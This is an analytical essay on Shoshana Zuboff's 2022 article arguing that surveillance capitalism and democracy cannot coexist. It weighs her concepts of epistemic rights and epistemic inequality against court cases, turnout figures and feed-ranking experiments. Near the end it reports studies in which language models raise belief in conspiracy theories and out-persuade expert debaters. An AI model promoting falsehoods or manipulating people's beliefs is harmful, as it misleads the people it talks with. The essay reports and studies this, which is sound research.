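# Shoshana Zuboff's "Surveillance Capitalism or Democracy?" and the idea of epistemic inequality

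## The 2022 article and its picture of surveillance capitalism as an institutional order

Shoshana Zuboff is an American social psychologist and professor emerita at Harvard Business School who has studied the spread of computers into work and daily life since the late 1970s. She coined the term "surveillance capitalism" in 2014, according to the Harvard Gazette, and made it famous with her 2019 book *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*.

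Surveillance capitalism refers to an economic logic in which companies take private human experience as free raw material, turn it into data, and sell predictions of what people will do. In *Surveillance Capitalism or Democracy*, Zuboff (2022) argues that this logic has become an institutional order, a self-sustaining set of firms, rules and routines, and that such an order cannot last alongside liberal democracy. The 79-page article appeared in the July 2022 issue of the open-access journal *Organization Theory*, although the PDF is dated 21 November. The journal ran it under the heading "Conversations and Controversies", which suits an article that argues a thesis and reports no new measurements. Zuboff draws on history, other people's research, leaked company documents, and interviews with data scientists and European officials whom she does not name.

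Zuboff had already described much of the economics in 2019. *Surveillance Capitalism and the Challenge of Collective Action* explained the pressures that push companies to gather more data (the "extraction imperative") and more revealing data (the "prediction imperative"). The 2022 article keeps this account, arranges it in four stages, and describes what companies take from government at each one. It also identifies surveillance capital's opponent more precisely, as the democratic state rather than "the entirety of our societies," the phrase she used in 2019. She treats the democratic state as a second institutional order with its own routines and ways of failing. Some of the article's cases, such as the exposure-notification software that Apple and Google released during the pandemic, postdate the book.

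### Google's leftover data

Zuboff's founding case is Google during the dot-com bust. In 2000 the company had an admired search engine but no good way to make money from it. It planned to sell licenses to corporate clients, and its investors were threatening to leave. Each search produced behavioral data, which Google had begun using to improve the search engine. Zuboff's 2019 account describes this as a closed loop, in which all the value users created by searching returned to them as better results and none was left for Google to sell. Advertisers themselves chose the search terms their ads would appear beside.

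In 2000 and 2001 Google's data scientists found that they could pool and analyze the leftover signals to predict a click-through rate, the share of people who will click on an ad. Google could now match ads to pages itself and sell advertisers a better chance of clicks. Zuboff calls the data that made this possible "behavioral surplus", meaning whatever a company collects beyond what it needs to improve its product. Whether data counts as surplus depends on how the company uses it. A search company that stores a misspelled query to correct the next one is improving its product. If it uses the same query to estimate whether the person who typed it will click on a loan offer, the query becomes surplus.

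Zuboff argues that people who search on Google are the source of its raw material, rather than its customers or, as the popular line has it, its product. In her account, Google sells predictions to businesses that want to know what someone will do next. Online advertising was only the first successful market for such predictions, much as cars were the first goods that manufacturers mass-produced at scale. As an example of how the business later developed, she cites a 2016 Facebook document on an AI system that took in trillions of data points a day and produced more than six million predictions a second.

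Secrecy is part of how Zuboff defines surveillance capitalism. She calls its foundation "secret massive-scale extraction", the collection of data about people, without their knowledge, in volumes large enough to predict behavior. She draws on a memoir by the former Google executive Douglas Edwards, in which the co-founder Larry Page avoids anything that might "stir the privacy pot". She also cites a 2003 Google patent application whose inventors explain how to infer a user's profile even when that user has left information out for privacy reasons. She dislikes the phrase "attention economy" because it suggests that people can protect themselves by looking away, when most of the collection happens out of their sight.

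Google's revenue rose by 3,590% between 2001 and 2004, from $86 million to $3.2 billion. Zuboff calls this the "surveillance dividend", and it is enough to explain why investors would want a share in the same method. But it is only a rough measure of what behavioral surplus was worth, because it covers the whole revenue of a young company in its fastest-growing years and doesn't separate click prediction from the other things Google was doing right. Zuboff reported in 2019 that Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, credited his "eureka moment" to the automated ad auctions that the economist Hal Varian developed. The auctions and the predictions worked together, and nobody in her account has tried to measure their contributions separately.

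### How "democracy stood down"

Zuboff writes in her first line, "Surveillance capitalism is what happened when US democracy stood down." Her history has two parts, one on the supply of data and one on the demand for it.

Supply came from an economic doctrine, Friedrich Hayek's argument that markets gather information no planner could hold and that authorities should therefore leave them alone. Milton Friedman popularized this doctrine, and Zuboff argues that politicians of both American parties had absorbed it by the 1990s. She quotes Larry Summers, Clinton's former Treasury Secretary, writing in 2006 that "we are now all Friedmanites". Her main evidence is the white paper on global electronic commerce that Bill Clinton and Al Gore issued in 1997, whose first principle was that "the private sector should lead". The administration wanted officials to review, revise or eliminate laws that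 might hinder online business, and it left privacy, content ratings and consumer protection largely to the companies. When Google made its discovery a few years later, no federal law prevented the company from using it.

In 2000 a majority of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, concluded that self-regulation was not enough and proposed basic federal privacy rules. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, however, security agencies wanted the data that companies were collecting. Peter Swire, who had been Clinton's chief counselor for privacy, recalls that Congress "lost interest in regulating information usage in the private sector". The legal scholar Jack Balkin explains that the Constitution restrains government surveillance but hardly protects information on private servers, so the agencies could get from companies what they could not easily collect themselves.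 Zuboff calls the resulting bargain "surveillance exceptionalism", an unwritten doctrine under which governments tolerated the companies' extraction of data because they wanted the data themselves. In 2013 the CIA's chief technology officer, Gus Hunt, told a conference that the agency tries to "collect everything and hang on to it forever", and thanked the internet companies for their part. Later that year Edward Snowden's leak revealed that the National Security Agency was collecting data from nine internet companies.

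I would trust the demand half more than the supply half.

Zuboff's account of the security bargain rests on insider testimony and close timing. For the supply half, she relies on a resemblance between Friedman's teaching and the white paper. But Anupam Chander, the legal scholar she follows for the 1990s, describes an "industrial policy favoring Internet entrepreneurs", in which American officials deliberately lowered the legal risks that the new companies faced. Friedman did not advocate favoring one industry. Such a policy also fits badly with Zuboff's image of a "void" that companies filled while democracy was absent, since the officials in her account were active, first as patrons and then as consumers of the data. Her claim that the 2000 privacy proposal would have set the world on a different path is a guess about a law Congress never passed. But the proposal does support the smaller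 point she needs, that another outcome was possible.

### What an institutional order is

Zuboff takes her central concept from sociology. In a 1991 essay that he and John Meyer reprinted in *Institutional Theory*, Ronald Jepperson treats institutionalization as the opposite of action. An institution, in his sense, endures through routines that reproduce themselves, without needing what he calls "recurrent collective mobilization". Payroll tax fits this definition because it is collected every month though hardly anyone decides anything, whereas a weekly protest lasts only as long as people decide each week to turn up. Peter Berger and Thomas Luckmann had made a related point in *The Social Construction of Reality* (1966), arguing that institutions control conduct by setting patterns in advance and that further controls become necessary only where institutionalization has not fully succeeded.

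Zuboff argues throughout the article that action is weaker than institutionalization. This puts reformers at a disadvantage, because content moderators have to make an effort every day against automated systems that run without any. But the companies also have to act to protect their position, and Zuboff takes their lobbying, threats and pleading as signs that their order is under threat and not yet secure. She points out that Big Tech has spent more on lobbying than the past records of the oil and tobacco industries, and that 94% of the members of Congress with jurisdiction over privacy and antitrust received contributions from the companies' political committees or lobbyists. The four largest companies and their allied groups spent $35.3 million in the first half of 2022, up 15% on a year earlier.

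The maxim may be right, but it can accommodate opposite behavior. One can read companies' silence as a sign that the order runs by itself and their lobbying as a sign of weakness, so it is hard to say what they could do that would count against the theory. Lobbying can also become routine, with permanent offices and annual budgets, and an industry that has lobbied successfully for twenty years does not look weak. The spending shows only that the companies believe legislation could hurt them.

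Deinstitutionalization is the reverse process, in which an order loses its self-sustaining routines and its authority. Zuboff writes that it can start with an outside shock, collective action, a worsening conflict with a rival order, or a build-up of conflicts inside the order itself. Each works by breaking what she calls the "aura of inevitability", the sense that no alternative exists. The order's defenders must then work to keep a position they used to hold without effort. They may succeed, or the order may collapse or settle into a new form ("reinstitutionalization"). The theory is not limited to companies, and Zuboff's larger claim is that democracy has been deinstitutionalizing while surveillance capitalism consolidated.

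### The four stages

Zuboff divides that consolidation into four stages, each named after a new economic operation. She argues that each operation transfers a power of governance to the companies and imposes a harm on society.

| Economic operation | Governance power taken | Social harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Commodification of human behavior: secret mass extraction of data ("economies of scale") | Annexation of epistemic rights: companies decide who knows about a person's life | Destruction of privacy; epistemic chaos, a corruption of information that society cannot bring under control |
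| 2. Concentration of knowledge production and consumption: a few firms hold the data, the computing power and the AI specialists ("economies of learning") | Epistemic authority: the firms decide what becomes knowledge and who receives it | Epistemic inequality: the gap between what people can know and what others can know about them |
| 3. Remote behavioral actuation: steering people at a distance, without their awareness ("economies of action") | Governance of individual and collective behavior | Artificial construction of reality: ranking systems displace open debate in settling what seems normal or true |
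| 4. Systemic dominance: control of digital infrastructure as leverage over states ("economies of domination") | Governance of governance: companies set terms for elected governments | Desocialization of society: trust moves from public institutions to private systems |

The columns reinforce one another. A new governance power strengthens the companies at the expense of the state, while the harms disorient and divide the public, which is then less able to resist the next transfer of power. The rows also build on each other. Prediction requires bulk data, which has little value without machine learning, so AI enters the argument at stage two. Detailed knowledge of people makes it possible to steer them. Companies that hold the data, the knowledge and the infrastructure can eventually refuse a government's request.

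Zuboff concludes from this sequence that the later harms are effects of the stage-one operations, so a lasting remedy must address stage one. She thinks legislators keep making a category error by treating privacy, disinformation and control over AI as separate problems, each with its own experts. Her claim about remedies is the most consequential in the scheme because her case for abolishing secret extraction depends on it, but the sequence alone does not prove it. It shows that stage one was a precondition for the later stages, but the later powers might persist even if extraction stopped today. Apple could refuse European governments in 2020 because it controlled the iPhone's operating system, and it would still have that control if it collected no behavioral data.

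Zuboff presents the stages as ideal types, simplified models that bring out the inner logic of a development, and uses companies to illustrate them. She illustrates most of stage one with Google and much of stage three with Facebook, opening stage three with Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. She acknowledges that every firm combines the stages differently and that some are further along. This is a reasonable way to describe a large and untidy change, but a company that doesn't fit the scheme does not refute it, and cases she selected for their fit cannot show how common the pattern is.

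The stages were different in an earlier version. On 29 January 2021, three weeks after the attack on the US Capitol, Zuboff (2021) wrote in the *New York Times*, in *The Coup We Are Not Talking About*, that an "epistemic coup" was under way, also in four stages: the appropriation of epistemic rights, a sharp rise in epistemic inequality, epistemic chaos, and the institutionalization of "epistemic dominance", in which private computational governance overrides democratic government. She wrote that the country was in the third stage.

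By 2022 Zuboff had renamed the stages after economic operations and moved the knowledge effects that used to define them into the columns for governance and harm. Epistemic rights and epistemic inequality stayed at stages one and two. Epistemic chaos moved from stage three to stage one, and remote behavioral actuation replaced it at stage three. She now calls the fourth stage "systemic dominance" and counts all four stages as "already visible", whereas earlier she had placed the fourth in the future.

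Moving chaos brings the scheme into line with a cause Zuboff had already named. In the 2021 essay, she called chaos a consequence of the companies' "bedrock commercial operations", which take in all data as equivalent whether it is true or false, and she already called for interrupting "surveillance economics". But she listed chaos third and described that stage by the algorithms that amplify and target corrupt information for profit. In the 2022 article, she puts the harm beside the operations she holds responsible for it, and traces the technical origin of those operations to Claude Shannon's 1948 theory of communication, which left the meaning of messages out of the engineering problem. Yet her stage-three material includes Facebook's 2018 redesign of its News Feed, a decision about ranking that, on her evidence, made the chaos considerably worse.

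## Epistemic rights and epistemic inequality

Zuboff thinks Google and Facebook took from their users the authority to decide who knows about their lives. Most people would say the companies took privacy, but in her view privacy depends on that authority. She places this loss within a larger "politics of knowledge", a contest over what people may know, who gets to know it, who decides who knows, and who decides who decides. In her account, epistemic rights ("epistemic" comes from the Greek word for knowledge) belong to individuals, and epistemic inequality describes a society in which a few companies have gathered most of those rights for themselves.

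### The right to decide who knows

In earlier work Zuboff defined epistemic rights as inalienable entitlements to learn and to know. In 2022 she keeps almost the same definition but adds that these are "decision rights". The most important to her is the right over "self/knowledge", her spelling for a person's private knowledge of their own experience. This right lets people decide whether to share that knowledge, with whom, how much and for what purpose. "Inalienable" means that they can use the right but can't sell it or sign it away. A woman who tells her doctor about a miscarriage is using it. If she ticked a box that let the clinic's software suppliers pass on whatever they learned about her from then on, she would be giving it up, and because the right is inalienable, the agreement would be void.

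Zuboff argues that this right comes before privacy, citing Justice William O. Douglas's dissent in the 1967 US Supreme Court case Warden v. Hayden. Douglas described privacy as a choice. A person should have "the freedom to select for himself the time and circumstances" of sharing secrets, and should decide how far the sharing goes. Zuboff takes this to mean that privacy is an effect of having the right to choose. So when a company takes the choice away, privacy passes from the user to the company. Google can keep secret what it has learned about a user, who can keep very little secret from Google. Talk of "losing" privacy leaves out the company's gain. The dissent is weak legal support, though, because Douglas was outvoted and was writing about a police search, not about companies.

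Zuboff next draws on the philosopher John Searle, who argued that people take many freedoms for granted and write them down as rights only when something threatens them. Free speech became a legal right once governments could suppress it, but nobody has declared a right to breathe. Zuboff calls the unwritten rights "elemental" and the written ones "juridical". The American right to privacy has a similar history, since Louis Brandeis argued for it in 1890 partly because newspaper photographers could now take strangers' pictures without their consent. As evidence that self/knowledge has reached the same point, Zuboff cites Amazon's 2019 announcement that its face-analysis service, Rekognition, could now detect fear, a capability that no one had needed a law against before. She concludes that these rights must now become law "if they are to exist at all".

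Searle explains when societies write a freedom down, but not which freedoms deserve it. In the nineteenth century, an American who couldn't pay his debts could move to another state where no lender had heard of him. Credit bureaus ended that, and few people concluded that debtors have an inalienable right to hide from lenders. Congress compromised in 1970 by barring the bureaus from reporting most bad debts after seven years. A threat to an old freedom is a reason to reexamine it, but Zuboff needs a further argument that the freedom she defends deserves protection. Her best argument is that people cannot govern themselves, alone or together, if others know them well enough to steer them.

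### Google Spain

Zuboff uses a Spanish case to show an epistemic right becoming law. In 2011 the Spanish data protection agency took up the complaints of ninety people who wanted Google to stop linking to pages about their pasts. One woman feared that her former husband would find her address. Another complainant, Mario Costeja González, had lost his home to foreclosure years earlier. He had long since settled the debt, but a search for his name still led to the foreclosure notice. On 13 May 2014 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled for him and established what is now known as the "right to be forgotten".

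Eric Schmidt of Google told shareholders that a right to be forgotten had collided with a right to know, and that the court had struck the wrong balance. Zuboff argues instead that only one right was at stake, the right to know about a person's past. In her view, Google took all of that right when it decided to index everyone's personal details without asking, and the court returned part of it to the individual. She therefore calls the right to be forgotten itself a right to know.

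But Costeja already knew about his foreclosure, and the ruling made it harder for other people to learn about it. *Understanding Privacy by Formalizing It* (2026) uses a distinction from earlier work by Markovich and Roy that fits the case better. In the narrow sense, epistemic rights concern what the holder of the right knows or believes, as with the right to know or freedom of belief. In the broad sense, they also include rights over what somebody else knows, such as privacy and the right to be forgotten. On this scheme, Zuboff is right that Costeja won an epistemic right, but it was not a right to know. Calling it one hides the fact that other people lost by the ruling, including anyone with a fair reason to look him up.

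The notice was still available to those people. The Spanish agency had rejected Costeja's complaint against the newspaper, which had published the notice lawfully, so the page stayed online. Google only had to remove the link from searches for his name. The court also wrote that a "fair balance" had to be found between the interest of internet users and the rights of the person concerned, and that the person's role in public life could shift the balance in favor of users. That is hard to reconcile with Zuboff's claim that no balancing took place.

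Her reading works better as an account of Google's position. Schmidt spoke as if the company were defending the public's right to know, but Google had appointed itself the judge of what the public would find. Even here the redistribution was partial, because people who want a link removed apply to Google and turn to a regulator or a court if it refuses. In Zuboff's terms, a democratic court now decides who decides, but Google still often decides who knows.

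### What a witness knows

Warden v. Hayden, the case Zuboff takes from Douglas, began with a robbery at a taxi company in Baltimore. Two drivers followed the robber to a house, and one radioed in what the robber was wearing and where he had gone. The robber had not chosen to share any of this. If he had an inalienable right to decide who knows about his life, then the drivers violated it, and nobody believes they did.

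Zuboff could answer that the right covers only private experience and that the drivers saw him in the street. But she also wants to stop companies from using people's faces as they walk down the street, where every passer-by can see them. Unlike the drivers, a face-recognition company records everybody, keeps the records and sells what it works out from them. That is a good reason to restrict the company, but it concerns organized collection on a large scale and does not require that individuals have a general authority over what others know about them.

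Reporters are a harder case because they do collect systematically, keep files and sell the results, often against the wishes of the people they write about. Zuboff herself relies on press reports that Mark Zuckerberg told his staff in 2018 that he had lost interest in steering Facebook toward "social good", which he hadn't chosen to share with her. Any law based on the right Zuboff proposes would need an exception for journalism, as EU data protection law already has. Somebody would then have to decide which stories qualify by weighing one person's control over information against other people's interest in knowing it.

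### Epistemic inequality and the division of learning

Zuboff has defined epistemic inequality in two ways. She earlier called it "unequal access to learning", which companies impose through hidden ways of capturing, producing, analyzing and controlling information. In 2022 she described it as the growing gap between "what I can know and what can be known about me". She treats these as one idea, and both apply to Facebook, but one can exist without the other. Residents of a remote village with no internet connection have poor access to learning, but companies know almost nothing about them. A hospital patient who can read her whole medical file has good access, though the hospital still knows far more about her than she knows about it. Neither definition includes a unit of measurement, so the claim that the gap is growing rests on examples.

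Epistemic inequality arises through what Zuboff calls the two texts. One is public and consists of everything people post, search for and read online. The other is a "shadow text" of what companies infer from it, which the people concerned can't read. Some of those inferences are wrong. If Amazon's software labels a calm woman as frightened, Amazon has made a mistake about her rather than learned something she would rather hide, and the mistake may harm her more than the truth would. The word "inequality" suggests that the companies know too much, and it leaves Zuboff without a way to describe the harm they do when their inferences are wrong.

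Zuboff takes her model for the social side of this from Émile Durkheim, one of the founders of sociology. Economists had long understood that dividing tasks makes a factory more productive. In *The Division of Labor in Society* (1893), Durkheim observed that specialization had also spread to government, the courts, science and the arts, and concluded that it held modern society together. Shared religion, kinship and custom had once bound people who lived much alike. People in an industrial city live differently from one another, but the baker needs the miller and both need the judge. Durkheim thought this mutual need could support a moral order, which he called "organic solidarity".

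Zuboff argues that the "division of learning," her term for how a society distributes knowledge and authority over it, has become the main principle of social order and now includes the division of labor. She gives two examples from work. The economist Daron Acemoglu found that companies use AI to make "excessive" cuts in labor costs, and attributed this to their choices rather than to the technology. People in poor countries earn very little for labeling the data that AI systems learn from, or for screening posts, while companies elsewhere own the resulting knowledge.

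Durkheim also described "pathological" forms of the division of labor, which set people against each other. Zuboff takes from him the idea that extreme inequality of power can make "conflict itself impossible", because the weaker side has no recognized right to fight. This is the most useful part of the comparison, because a gap in knowledge can't be pathological in itself. Every form of specialization produces one. A patient benefits from her dentist knowing more about her teeth than she does, and she can ask to see the X-ray, get a second opinion or sue. Zuboff reports that the advertising industry's standard categories for auctioning ads include "Panic/Anxiety Disorders". A person whom a company has put in that category doesn't know there is anything to dispute.

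### Neighboring ideas

Several other writers use similar terms for different things. In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker described two ways of wronging people as knowers. A jury that disbelieves a witness because he is Black commits "testimonial" injustice. A woman whose boss harassed her before the term "sexual harassment" existed suffered "hermeneutical" injustice, because her society lacked a concept for what had happened to her. In both cases, the victims can't get others to take in what they know. Zuboff is concerned with people's inability to stop others from knowing about them. The two ideas overlap in one way, because the targets of secret behavioral data collection could hardly complain about it before anyone had a name for it. Zuboff's work did a good deal to supply that vocabulary.

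Economists call it information asymmetry when one party to a deal knows more than the other. In George Akerlof's classic example from 1970, a seller knows that a used car is a bad one, a problem that a warranty can solve. Zuboff is concerned with hidden knowledge about a person, who usually has no part in the deal because the company sells its prediction to someone else. Insurers traditionally worried that customers knew their own risks better than the company did, but this asymmetry can reverse. Zuboff mentions General Motors' plan for insurance based on behavior, with systems that follow a driver's eyes and head. Such an insurer may know more about how someone drives than the driver does.

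Lani Watson's 2021 work made epistemic rights an established category in philosophy. *Understanding Privacy by Formalizing It* reports that Watson understands them as rights that protect and govern the distribution and accessibility of epistemic goods, such as information and understanding. A patient's right to hear her diagnosis is one example, and it has nothing to do with surveillance. Mathias Risse, a political philosopher at Harvard, comes closer to Zuboff, who cites his "right to exercise human intelligence". But Risse separates people's role as knowers from their role as objects of other people's knowledge, and gives each role its own rights. Zuboff could do the same without weakening her argument, because her strongest claims are about people as objects of knowledge and don't need the awkward idea that being forgotten is a way of knowing.

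### Who controls artificial intelligence

Zuboff places AI in the second of her four stages, where controlling AI lets a few firms decide what becomes knowledge. To show how commercial interests shape research, she quotes an academic who says that a university might ask how social media changes the way people think, while a company might ask whether people who post sad things use the product for longer.

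Her main source on the AI market is a 2021 study by Michael Jacobides, Stefano Brusoni and François Candelon, who found "remarkable and growing concentration" in a handful of large technology firms. They also described "economies of learning", in which a company with more data learns faster and so pulls further ahead. Zuboff adds that more than 211 AI professors took full-time or part-time industry posts between 2004 and 2018, and that 57% of new computer science PhDs in the United States went to industry in 2016, while 11% became tenure-track faculty. When Congress set up a commission on AI and national security in 2018, Schmidt chaired it, and 11 of the 13 members besides him and his deputy were technology executives.

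These numbers cover the years before ChatGPT and do not directly measure what the giants control. The 57% includes people who joined banks and start-ups, and 211 professors over that period comes to about fifteen a year. More recent figures appear in *Epistemic rights in the age of artificial intelligence* (Hantula, Vahti and colleagues, 2026), a memorandum for Sitra, Finland's public innovation fund. It cites a 2023 estimate that Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together employed over 33,000 AI experts, and reports that Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon control about two thirds of the world's cloud computing market. Both figures suggest concentration, but neither shows whether universities are losing AI researchers faster than before.

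Near the end of the article, Zuboff makes the stronger claim that the giants' domination of AI "wholly depends" on their advantage in secretly extracting data about people. The AI market of late 2026 counts against this. Her five giants are Google, Apple, Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft, but only Google is among the three leading makers of AI models. The other two, OpenAI and Anthropic, started without a search engine or social network that could collect behavioral data. They trained their models largely on text from the web and needed vast computing power. Zuboff herself describes advantages the giants have besides data about people, including advanced chips, data centers, undersea cables and scarce specialists.

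Zuboff could reply that extraction paid for all of it. This is largely true of Google and Facebook, which depend on advertising revenue, but less true of Microsoft and Amazon, which had large software, retail and cloud businesses.

She could also point out that the newcomers are not independent. Microsoft invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google invested in Anthropic. Hantula and colleagues describe how, in such partnerships, the giants supplied computing power that the start-ups badly needed in return for access to many of their innovations. This is good evidence that a few companies still have power over the field. But that power comes from owning data centers, so a ban on secret extraction would not remove it.

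Training data fits Zuboff's account more closely. Developers took text from the web without asking the people who wrote it, and Hantula and colleagues note that this text has included copyrighted work and sometimes personal health information. Zuboff would recognize the treatment of what people produce as free raw material. But her definition of extraction concerns data that companies gather to predict what people will do. Most of this text was written for others to read, and the models learn from it to predict words. The two practices are different, though one can object to both.

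AI assistants may support Zuboff's argument better than training data does. Many can now read a user's email, calendar and files, and remember earlier conversations. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) draws on Zuboff to propose that companies whose systems keep such histories will widen epistemic inequality, and that the size of the effect would depend on whether the data is shared with regulators and researchers or placed under trustees. This prediction is untested, but the reasoning is sound, because people forget most of what they have said to an assistant and the company can keep all of it. Hantula and colleagues add that when the tech giants build AI into services that already have enormous numbers of users, they gain a steady supply of data on how people use it. But users often connect their accounts knowingly, so epistemic inequality can grow without secrecy.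 This is a problem for Zuboff's theory, which treats secret extraction as the root cause.

### Sitra's four rights

Hantula and colleagues have tried to make epistemic rights usable for schools, public offices and companies. They start from a framework by the Finnish media scholar Hannu Nieminen rather than from Zuboff, and adapt it to generative AI. In their version, everyone should have equal access to truthful information about how companies develop and use AI, and an equal chance to gain the skills to understand it. Everyone should also be able to take part in decisions about AI's direction and form opinions about it free from coercion and manipulation.

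The memorandum's proposals are modest and concrete. On access, Hantula and colleagues point to the City of Helsinki's public register of the AI systems it uses, and criticize the EU's AI Act for guaranteeing ordinary citizens little more than a summary of a model's training data. On skills, they cite research that three quarters of Finnish early childhood and basic education teachers had not used AI applications. They present Belgium's citizens' panel on AI as a model for participation. On undue influence, they report that the largest technology companies increased their EU lobbying spending by 16.5% between 2021 and 2023, to €113 million, and they want civil society groups to be funded to help write technical standards.

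All four are mainly rights to know about AI and to have a say in it. They do not include the right at the center of Zuboff's theory, which is the right to decide who knows about oneself. A country could publish every register and train every teacher while companies went on collecting as much personal data as before. But the Finnish approach avoids the problem with witnesses and reporters, because a right to understand how a public office uses AI does not restrict what others may legitimately know.

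Hantula and colleagues also differ from Zuboff over the source of epistemic inequality. They write that democratic decision-making produces it too, because complex policy depends on the knowledge of a small "epistemic elite" of officials and experts, and they mention Finnish worries that such people have too much influence. Zuboff looks to democratic institutions to return knowledge to the public, but on the Finnish account those institutions also need to address the inequality they produce themselves.

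## Why Zuboff says surveillance capitalism and democracy cannot both last

Zuboff calls the conflict between surveillance capitalism and democracy a "death match". She does not set out the argument in numbered steps, but it has three premises:

1. Surveillance capitalism must extract data about people on a massive scale, because it sells predictions and more data makes them more accurate.
2. This extraction damages what democracy needs: reliable information, people's control over their own behavior, and the authority of elected governments.
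3. The damage grows as the companies grow, so each side gains what the other loses.

Zuboff concludes that only one of surveillance capitalism and democracy will keep the power to rule, and that it will absorb the other's functions. In the abstract she writes that it is not possible to "have" both, but in the body of the article she uses "sustain" instead. The United States has had both for more than twenty years, so only the second version can be right. It is a prediction, and she gives no date for it.

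The first premise is nearly true by definition. If Google went back to matching ads only to the words in a search, it might still make money, but it would no longer be a surveillance capitalist company in Zuboff's sense. The argument depends much more on the claim about damage.

### Blindness by design

Claude Shannon's theory of communication ignored what messages mean, because a telephone line has to carry a weather report and a string of nonsense equally well. Zuboff calls this indifference "blindness by design". She thinks it made sense for telephony and codebreaking but led to epistemic chaos when Facebook extended it to conversation among billions of people. Facebook profits from the volume of data, and any test of truth would restrict the flow.

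One of Zuboff's main pieces of evidence is a 2021 document in which Facebook's privacy engineers compared the company's data to ink poured into a lake. They feared they could not promise regulators that a particular kind of personal data would be kept out of a particular use. The admission is serious, but it concerns where data goes, and a company that tracked its data perfectly could still promote lies.

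The comparison with Shannon also leaves out Facebook's control over who sees each post. The telephone network carries messages regardless of their meaning, as Shannon would have wanted, but a lie told over it reaches only the person on the other end. Zuboff's account of the 2018 News Feed change is about how Facebook decides which posts to show to whom. Comments and other signs of engagement had fallen throughout 2017, which alarmed executives. Mark Zuckerberg announced a new feed that would favor friends and family and "bring people closer together". Its algorithm awarded points for likes, shares, comments and emojis, and spread high-scoring posts more widely. Posts that started arguments did well. Political parties in Poland and elsewhere in Europe complained that they now had to publish more negative material to be seen.

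In April 2019 a Facebook data scientist proposed limiting the spread of posts that had passed through long chains of resharing. The method had worked in tests on civic and health information, but Zuckerberg rejected the proposal because he feared losing "positive" engagement. The company could therefore see what its ranking did and had a way to reduce the harm. This strengthens Zuboff's case against Facebook's incentives, but it also makes "blindness" a poor description of the company's conduct.

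It is harder to say whether the ranking changes people's politics. During the 2020 US election, Meta let outside academics run experiments on users who had agreed to take part. Andrew Guess and colleagues, who published their results in 2023, gave some users a chronological feed for three months. These users spent much less time on Facebook and saw less uncivil content, but more content from untrustworthy sources. Their political attitudes and their hostility to the other party did not measurably change. In a companion experiment, the researchers removed reshared posts. Users saw less untrustworthy news but also knew less about current events, and their attitudes again did not measurably change.

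These results are evidence against the idea that a few months of algorithmic ranking make people more extreme, but they are less informative about the previous decade. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that Meta had emergency measures against misinformation in place during part of the study, so the ordinary feed probably contained less misinformation than usual. An experiment on individual users also cannot detect what the Polish parties described, because changing one person's feed does not change what politicians post.

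A newer experiment did find an effect. During the 2024 campaign, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to rerank the feeds of 1,256 users of X for about ten days. Moving posts hostile to political opponents further down warmed users' feelings toward the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale, and moving such posts up cooled those feelings by a similar amount. The effect is modest, but it supports Zuboff's claim that ranking can harm public life. The experiment also shows that software can now classify posts by their meaning and rank them accordingly.

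Chatbots provide further evidence that indifference to truth is a choice. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory with a language model that argued for or against it. The models could substantially raise belief as well as lower it. But a simple instruction to give only accurate information made them far worse at promoting conspiracies, and GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote them. Zuboff could still question whether a company would give that instruction if falsehood were more profitable.

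### The Trump campaign of 2016

Zuboff's main example of remote behavioral actuation is Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. In 2020 Channel 4 News in London reported on a leaked campaign database covering almost 200 million American voters. The campaign had marked some of them, including about 3.5 million Black voters, for "deterrence", meaning it wanted them to stay home. It then used Facebook ads, many visible only to the people it targeted, to turn them against Hillary Clinton.

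The database is good evidence of what the campaign wanted. Zuboff goes further and writes that these citizens gave up their right to vote in response to hidden mechanisms. Between 2012 and 2016, Black turnout fell by 5.3 percentage points in swing states, where the campaign concentrated its targeting, but it also fell by 4.3 points elsewhere. Barack Obama was on the ballot in 2012 and not in 2016, and national Black turnout returned to roughly its 2004 level.

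That leaves a difference of one percentage point. The ads may not explain all of it, because swing states also get more of every other kind of campaigning, and Wisconsin had a strict new voter ID law. If the ads caused the whole difference, they kept about one in a hundred eligible Black voters in those states from voting. That could matter in a state like Wisconsin, which Trump won by fewer than 23,000 votes, but the figures cannot prove that the ads had this effect.

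Her most striking numbers come from a single Milwaukee precinct with 1,440 potential voters, 80% of them Black. The campaign had marked 636 people there, and only 206 of them (32%) voted. Turnout in the whole precinct was 56%, which implies that about three quarters of the unmarked residents voted. The campaign chose its targets from detailed profiles, and if it tended to pick people who seldom voted, this large gap would have appeared without any ads. A fair test would need a group of similar people whom the campaign left alone, though even the 2012 voting records of the 636 would help.

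Zuboff also quotes the Facebook executive Andrew Bosworth, who called it the best digital ad campaign he had ever seen. Facebook sold the ads. Zuboff leaves out that, in the same passage of his memo, Bosworth denied that the campaign had been microtargeting, or telling different people different things. He had reasons to deny it, but the denial still makes his praise poor evidence for the power of microtargeting.

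Facebook's research gives Zuboff firmer support. On the day of the 2010 midterm elections, the company showed about 61 million users a reminder to vote. Seeing the faces of friends who had already voted raised a user's likelihood of voting by 0.39 of a percentage point, and the researchers estimated that the reminder produced about 340,000 extra votes. A company that can add that many votes has real political power, even if it hardly affects any one person. However, the reminder was openly displayed, and users could ignore it.

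### Persuasion, open and covert

Zuboff thinks this power comes from detailed secret knowledge of each person. Research on political microtargeting gives this view limited support. In 2023 Ben Tappin and colleagues found that matching ads to people could make the ads considerably more persuasive, at least on one policy issue. But using more than one personal characteristic brought no further gain, and a campaign can learn one characteristic, such as a voter's party, without trillions of data points. In 2025 Argyle and colleagues found that messages AI had customized to the reader worked little better than one generic message.

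Two experiments from 2026 distinguish open persuasion from covert persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared AI systems with human persuaders in text conversations about British policy. The AI moved opinion 4.6 percentage points further than elite debaters did, even though the debaters had helped choose the topics, prepared for hours and could win cash bonuses. Of the people who initially opposed the AI's position, 48% ended up supporting it. The AI was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for charity.

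The AI's advantage came from the speed and quantity of its arguments. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at human length and speed, it did no better than coached debaters.

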